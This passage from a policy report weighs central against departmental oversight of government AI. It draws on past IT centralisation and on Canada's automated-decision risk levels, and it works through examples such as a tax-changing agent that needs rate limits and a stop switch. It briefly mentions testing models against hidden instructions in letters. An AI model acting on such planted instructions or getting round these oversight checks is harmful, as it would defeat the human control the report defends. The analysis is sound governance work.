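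In 2007, a review of ten options found that none would pay for itself within ten years, but the government continued and approved another A$243 million. The authority concluded that the government should have closed the office then, but accepted that ministers had less information at the time. Each agency that joined made closure more expensive.

In 2011 the authority estimated that continuing as planned would cost A$2.23 billion over ten years, while closing the office and returning the work to agencies would cost A$1.92 billion. It warned against relying on these figures alone, because they were projections based on the agencies' own reports of staff savings. The government decided to close the office, according to iTnews' *Western Australia to scrap shared IT services office*.

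### The NHS in England

England's National Programme for IT in the NHS was much larger. The government launched it in 2002 and wanted electronic care records for patients across the country by 2010. Central officials signed contracts worth about £6 billion with a few large suppliers, which would install record systems region by region. In 2006, the National Audit Office estimated that the programme would cost about £12 billion in total.

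Hospitals organise their work differently, and many did not want the systems the centre had bought for them. Suppliers fell years behind. Accenture left the programme, and the government ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. In 2011 the auditors found that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records had not been value for money, and the government announced that it would dismantle the programme.

Two years later, the auditors reported an expected final cost of £9.8 billion. This was less than the 2006 estimate, partly because many hospitals never received the systems planned for them. Staying within budget was therefore not enough to show that the programme had succeeded.

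The programme did deliver a national network and digital storage for X-rays. An X-ray image is much the same in every hospital, but a care record has to fit how each hospital admits, treats and discharges its patients. The same government ran both kinds of project under the same programme, so its leadership and general competence are unlikely to explain the whole difference in results.

### Where central IT worked

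These four reforms are well known partly because they went badly, and successful reforms attract less attention. Large IT projects often exceed their budgets whoever runs them, and a few go over by 200% or more. A government that merges forty small projects into one has fewer projects that can fail, but a failure can be forty times as large and much more likely to lead to a public inquiry.

Canada's auditors documented how Shared Services Canada quickly expanded public servants' remote access to government networks when the pandemic sent them home. It also helped the national information line move to remote working, so staff could keep answering calls when demand was at a record high. The need was the same almost everywhere, and one organisation already controlled the network. In Britain, auditors thought well of the savings from GOV.UK, a website that departments could likewise share without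 changing much of their casework.

Central oversight of projects also did some good. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets IT policy for departments, monitored 22 high-risk projects in May 2023, and the auditors found its advice on scope, schedule and cost effective. But departments had about 2,100 active projects, and the secretariat said it could oversee only 15 to 25 at a time. The 22 it monitored accounted for about 12% of planned costs. The secretariat did not have a full list of projects, so it couldn't be sure it was monitoring the riskiest ones.

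The evidence on security is mixed. The Auditor General of Canada's *Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025) found that only 63 of the 85 federal organisations required to use the central secure internet service did so. Of another 119 that could choose, only 24 used it. The auditors thought this uneven use left gaps in the government's defences, which is a reasonable argument for central security services and for checking that organisations use them.

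The same audit found that three central bodies failed to share information during an attack in January 2024, and the delay gave the attacker longer access to personal information. Centralising security in three organisations can therefore create new communication problems between them.

The central internet service blocked 6.6 trillion suspicious events in a year, including routine network scans as well as serious attacks. This figure shows how busy the service was. To estimate how much harm the service prevented, the auditors would have needed to compare successful attacks on organisations inside and outside it, after allowing for how attractive each organisation was as a target.

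### How much of this applies to AI

Most of these reforms were meant to provide systems such as mailboxes, payrolls or patient records. A team that reviews AI safety doesn't have to move half a million mailboxes or learn 70 sets of pay rules. Queensland's payroll is therefore weak evidence against a central safety team, but stronger evidence against making every department use one AI application for specialised casework.

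The difference between equipment and applications probably applies to AI too. Departments could share secure computers for running AI models, just as they share data centres. A tool that sorts letters is more like payroll, because the benefits office and the tax office treat different letters as urgent. If the centre built one sorting tool for both, it would have to add special rules for each office or make the offices change how they work, the same choice that caused Western Australia's centralisation to fail.

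The Canadian figures on oversight are the most relevant, because they describe people reviewing other people's projects. A central AI team that could handle 25 cases at once and spent three months on each would finish 100 a year, so it would need almost four and a half years to review the 445 high-impact uses on the US list. It could review the most dangerous uses much sooner, but only if departments told it which they were.

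None of this research measures harm that central control prevented. The study of American states relied on a ranking of how well they used technology, and the audits mainly looked at money, deadlines and service. A central AI team could approve everything on time and within budget without making anybody safer. It could also do badly on all these measures and still be worth having if it stopped one system from wrongly cutting off thousands of people's benefits.

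Failures of ordinary IT are also easier to notice than failures of AI. Queensland's nurses knew something was wrong when they looked at their pay, and Saskatchewan's emergency crews knew as soon as their radios went silent. If an AI tool puts someone's letter at the bottom of the pile, that person may never find out. A government could therefore take much longer to discover that central AI review was failing than Western Australia took to discover that its payroll didn't work.

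Canada may soon provide better evidence. Shared Services Canada is now mainly responsible for deploying AI tools across the federal government. According to the briefing notes published with Jones's statement in March, it was working to begin rolling out that spring an AI assistant it had built, CANChat. Its auditors could learn much more this time if departments recorded how long their work took and how many mistakes they made before staff started using the assistant.

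## Dividing the powers between centre and departments

A central AI team that has time to review 25 systems needs a way to find the 25 most dangerous, and departments need a way to approve the rest. A government can divide the work by risk, by how well each department reviews systems, or by task, with the centre testing models and departments approving each use. It can also let a department go ahead if the centre misses a deadline, or let departments launch systems without central approval but give the centre the power to suspend them afterwards.

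### Canada's four levels

Canada divides approvals by risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before a system goes live, the department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four risk levels. The level determines the required safeguards and who must approve the system.

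| Level | Risk score | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The official who runs the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

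The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, the secretariat proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve Levels I and II. It proposed no change to the approvals for Levels III and IV.

Level IV is central gatekeeping, because the department needs the Treasury Board's approval before it can proceed. The British spend controls also required central approval, but whether a department needed it depended mostly on price.

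The score comes from the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of those points, the system's impact on people and the environment for 52, the project for 22, the system itself for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as consultation, privacy protection and audit trails. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%.

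Adding up points in this way can give odd results. A system with the maximum score in every area except data would have 114 points, or 67%, and stay in Level III. To reach Level IV, it would need about 15 more points from the data area, however badly it could hurt people.

The discount can also remove the central veto. A system that scores 80% belongs in Level IV, but good answers about precautions reduce its score to 68%, so the department can approve it without going to ministers. A system that scores 55% drops to 47%, which puts it in Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but the tool pools them into one total, so a department could earn the discount largely for protecting privacy when the main danger was that the system would refuse people money they were owed.

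The instructions also tell a team that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk it means a team can get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer. If a team couldn't answer ten risk questions worth three points each, its score could be 18 percentage points too low, which is most of the width of a level. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer, and would give the team a reason to find out.

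### Do departments understate the risk?

A department that fills in its own questionnaire has a reason to prefer a low score, just as US agencies have a reason to drop the high-impact label.

Canada's main check is peer review. Under the secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses experts with at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. The experts first check the assessment's answers and impact level. If they find a discrepancy that could change the assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. The assistant deputy minister receives their report and the department's response before the system launches, and the department publishes the report or a summary.

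This is a better check than an anonymous comment in a file, although the reviewers have no veto. Its main weakness is that it begins at Level II, so a team that understates its system's risk enough to reach Level I has no reviewer who could correct the score.

Random audits of low-scoring systems would help, but the threat of delay alone would not deter much. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review. Suppose a department saves three months by claiming Level I, and the centre audits one Level I system in ten. A department that cared only about speed would save time on average unless being caught delayed it by more than 30 months.

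Making a senior official personally responsible may work better. The 2024 draft would have the assistant deputy minister approve the assessment and send the secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. In *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the secretariat describes this as a signed report meant to "increase and verify" compliance. The department would have to send the summary before launch but would not have to wait for a reply. A signature should discourage deliberate understatement, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes, because the person signing may know no more about the model than the team that filled in the form.

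In *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, the secretariat recorded calls from people outside government for a public register, stronger oversight and better assessments. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the campaign group AIGS Canada went further and proposed compulsory safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group compares advanced AI with nuclear power and aviation.

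In a safety case, the department has to explain why its precautions address its particular risks, which a total score can't show. Requiring one would be excessive for most Level I tools. At Level IV, the reader would have to be able to spot a bad argument, and ministers on the Treasury Board would need to obtain that expertise.

### Earned autonomy

The UK tried dividing approvals by the department's capability as well as the project's risk. In *Understanding the new Digital and Technology Spend controls* (2024), the Central Digital and Data Office team that then ran the controls described large differences in departments' capacity, skills and maturity. Departments with good internal assurance could approve low- and medium-risk cases themselves, while the central team focused on high-risk and expensive ones.

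The test was how well a department met the government's functional standard for digital work. Departments that passed could also get higher spending thresholds, according to Say's *CDDO to require ‘earned autonomy’ for Whitehall digital spending*. This gave departments a reason to improve and let the centre withdraw where it added little.

For AI, it is hard to decide what a department must prove. A department can keep its software projects on budget without knowing how to find bias in a fraud model. The centre may not learn much from the department's record of reviewing AI either, because harmful proposals are fairly rare. To be 95% confident that a department's reviewers miss fewer than one harmful system in ten, the centre would have to see them catch 29 in a row. If they saw two a year, that would take more than 14 years.

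A department with weak staff could therefore wait indefinitely. Its reviewing might get worse, because the central team would make the department's hardest decisions and its reviewers would get no practice. Good reviewers would also prefer to work in a department that trusted them.

The centre could solve much of this by testing departments' reviewers. It could give them a few dozen old proposals whose results it knows, including enough good ones that a reviewer who refused everything would fail. Reviewers who did badly could work alongside the central team for six months and try again. A department's autonomy should also expire, since the department may earn it with two excellent people who then leave.

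Britain's reform of April 2026 gave departments much of this autonomy without requiring them to qualify for it. That solved the problem of departments that might never qualify, but it also removed the test they would have had to pass.

### Central tests and local approval

Governments can divide these powers by task. A central team tests each model once and publishes the results, and each department then decides whether the model is good enough for a particular job. GSA and the US government's testing centre have begun to work this way on the USAi platform.

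The central team's test result may not apply to a department's own files. Suppose a model misreads 1% of typed letters and 12% of handwritten ones. The central team tests it on 900 typed letters and 100 handwritten ones, and reports an error rate of 2.1%. In a benefits office where 80% of the letters are handwritten, the rate would be 9.8%, so the office would be wrong to rely on the central test even though it was accurate for the letters it tested.

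This arrangement fails when each side assumes the other has checked something, so they should write down who checks what. The central team might test whether hidden instructions in a letter can change the model's behaviour, and repeat the test for each new version. The department would test accuracy on its own letters, compare results for different groups of people, and make sure caseworkers could manage if the model stopped working.

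Governments had to make a similar division when they moved to cloud computing. The Niskanen Center's *AI in government from tools to transformation* reports that the move sped up only after agencies adopted clearer "shared-responsibility models", which set out which security tasks belong to the supplier and which to the customer. Agencies also improved their contracts, training and migration methods at about that time, so the faster move can't be attributed to these models alone.

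### When silence means yes

A deadline lets a department go ahead if the central team has not replied within, say, 30 days. The United States regulates drug trials this way. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration and may start 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold.

For AI, such a deadline would limit delay but not risk. Suppose departments submit 150 proposals in ten weeks, 15 of them harmful, and the central team has time to review 100. It catches 80% of the harmful systems it reviews. If it takes proposals in the order they arrive, it will review about 10 harmful ones and stop 8. The other 7 will go ahead, including 5 that nobody at the centre has read. If it can pick out the riskiest 100 from their forms, it may review all 15 and stop 12. A deadline therefore works much better when the centre has a reliable way to sort proposals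 by risk.

Both sides can also manipulate the 30-day limit. A department can send its proposal just before Christmas, and a busy reviewer can ask a trivial question to restart the 30 days. Allowing only one pause per proposal would limit the reviewer's ability to do this. The central team's silence is a poor reason to proceed with a system that could stop someone's benefits, because the team is most likely to be silent when it has too much work.

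### Suspending a system after launch

A government could instead let departments launch AI systems freely, provided they put each one on a compulsory register, and give a central team the power to suspend any system. Aviation regulators have this kind of power over aircraft in service. In March 2019 the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. Many other countries had already done so.

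The American delay shows one way this can fail. Officials want proof of a fault before they disrupt a service, but waiting for it can be a mistake. Suppose a letter-sorting tool saves a department £20,000 a week, and a suspected fault, if real, does £500,000 of harm a week. Suspending the tool is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is more than 4%.

The power to suspend is also easy to abuse, as the president's ban on Anthropic suggests. A suspension could end automatically after two weeks unless the central team published its evidence. This would leave time to investigate a fault but make it harder to disguise a political ban as a safety measure.

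The power to suspend suits systems whose mistakes show up early and can be corrected by officials, because even a quick suspension comes too late for the first people harmed.

### Canada, Britain and the United States compared

| Power | Canada | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how risky a use is | The department, by questionnaire | The department | The agency, starting from OMB's list |
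| Reviewing it before launch | Experts chosen by the department, from Level II | The department's assurers and AI governance board | Someone in the agency who did not develop it, if it is high-impact |
| Approving the riskiest uses | The Treasury Board | The department, unless the Treasury must approve the spending | The agency official who accepts the risk |
| Informing the centre | A published assessment | A transparency record for some tools; a pipeline entry for large projects | A yearly inventory and reports of waivers |

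In all three countries, the department does most of the monitoring after launch.

Of the three governments, only Canada's has a central veto that depends on risk. A cheap but high-risk eligibility system could go to ministers there, while a British department or a US agency could usually approve it alone.

Canada's directive has a large gap, however, because it covers only decisions and assessments about clients, such as people applying for a benefit or a visa. An AI agent that managed a department's computer network could do serious damage without making a decision about any client, so it could fall outside the directive.

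### Common procedures or departmental freedom?

In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, Langevin argues that agencies should judge risks differently, because a tool that helps doctors can hurt people in different ways from one that helps police. But Langevin warns against letting each agency invent its own procedures for reviews and waivers, because protection would then depend on how well staffed the agency is.

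The UK Treasury favours delegation because it keeps accountability clear. This is an argument against a central veto but not against a common procedure, since a department can follow one and still make the decision itself. The Treasury and Langevin disagree mainly over weak departments. The Treasury expects to notice them by scrutinising their processes, while Langevin would set a minimum standard for every department.

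A session summary from Wilton Park, which holds policy conferences for the British government, gives the centre more jobs. It recommends a central function that sets standards, coordinates buying, manages risk and keeps a portfolio of uses, "while allowing departmental innovation". It leaves open the hard question of whether the central function could refuse a department.

Whether common procedures would be enough depends on why small agencies do badly. If they don't know what a good review looks like, a standard form and a worked example could help a lot. If they have nobody who can test a model, the form will improve only their paperwork. Langevin recognises this and wants agencies to have both technical specialists and people who understand the work. A small agency may never be able to afford all these staff, so it would need to borrow reviewers from the centre or a larger department.

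### Three systems under one arrangement

Suppose a government adopts Canada's four levels, adds a central team that tests every model, and lets that team suspend any system for two weeks. The government is considering a meeting summariser, a model that scores benefit claims for fraud, and an agent that can change tax records. For the table, suppose that the fraud model is rated Level III and the tax agent Level IV.

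| | Meeting summariser | Fraud score | Tax agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model | Central team | Central team | Central team |
| Tests the use | The staff who will use it | The department and one outside expert | The tax authority and two outside experts |
| Approves | A manager | The head of the department | A committee of ministers |
| Monitors | People who attended the meetings | The department, with figures sent to the centre | The tax authority, with incidents reported to the centre |
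| Can stop it | The manager or the centre | The department or the centre | Any duty officer or the centre |

For a meeting summariser, the central team checks whether the model is secure, and a manager tries the tool at a few meetings and approves it. If it only writes minutes of internal meetings, it needs no impact assessment under the Canadian rules. If caseworkers start using it to summarise interviews with claimants, the department would have to complete an assessment, because the tool would then be helping them make decisions about clients. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that support such decisions in the directive's scope.

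Someone has to notice the change, but some staff won't have told their manager that they use AI. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 1,265 civil servants by the think tank Re:State. About 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those users, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, at least sometimes used tools their department had not given them. A long approval process for a summariser would probably increase that share, which is a good reason to let a manager approve one in an afternoon.

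Before a department uses a model to score claims for fraud, the central team tests the model's security, and the department runs the model on old claims that investigators have checked thoroughly. An outside expert examines the results and the risk score. The head of the department then decides whether to launch the model. A member of staff makes the final decision on each claim, and anyone who is refused gets an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

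After launch, the department records complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the model, as Canada's 2024 draft proposed. These overrulings are particularly useful. If staff clear 60% of flagged claimants over 55 but only 20% of younger ones, the model is probably flagging too many older people. The department should investigate without waiting for appeals, and the central team could suspend the model if the department refused.

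The tax agent needs the most care because it acts on records instead of just giving advice. The tax authority first runs it on copies, where its mistakes can't change anyone's bill. The outside experts write separate reports, and ministers decide whether to give it access to real records.

At Level IV a human must make the final decision, so the agent can propose changes that affect what people owe but can't make them. But this safeguard can become meaningless if the agent works too fast. If it proposes 2,000 changes an hour, a single official approving them has 1.8 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, 20 officials can check 400 an hour, and the authority should limit the agent to that rate. Ministers who approved the system would need to know this number, because a later manager could remove the protection by cutting the team to five without changing the software.

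The authority's own staff have to be able to stop the agent immediately. A central team might take a day to hear about a fault, and an agent making 400 changes an hour, day and night, could alter 9,600 records in that time. Stopping it halfway through a job could leave someone's income updated but not their tax bill, so the agent should log each change so that staff can reverse it. The authority should also practise stopping the agent on the copied records before launch.
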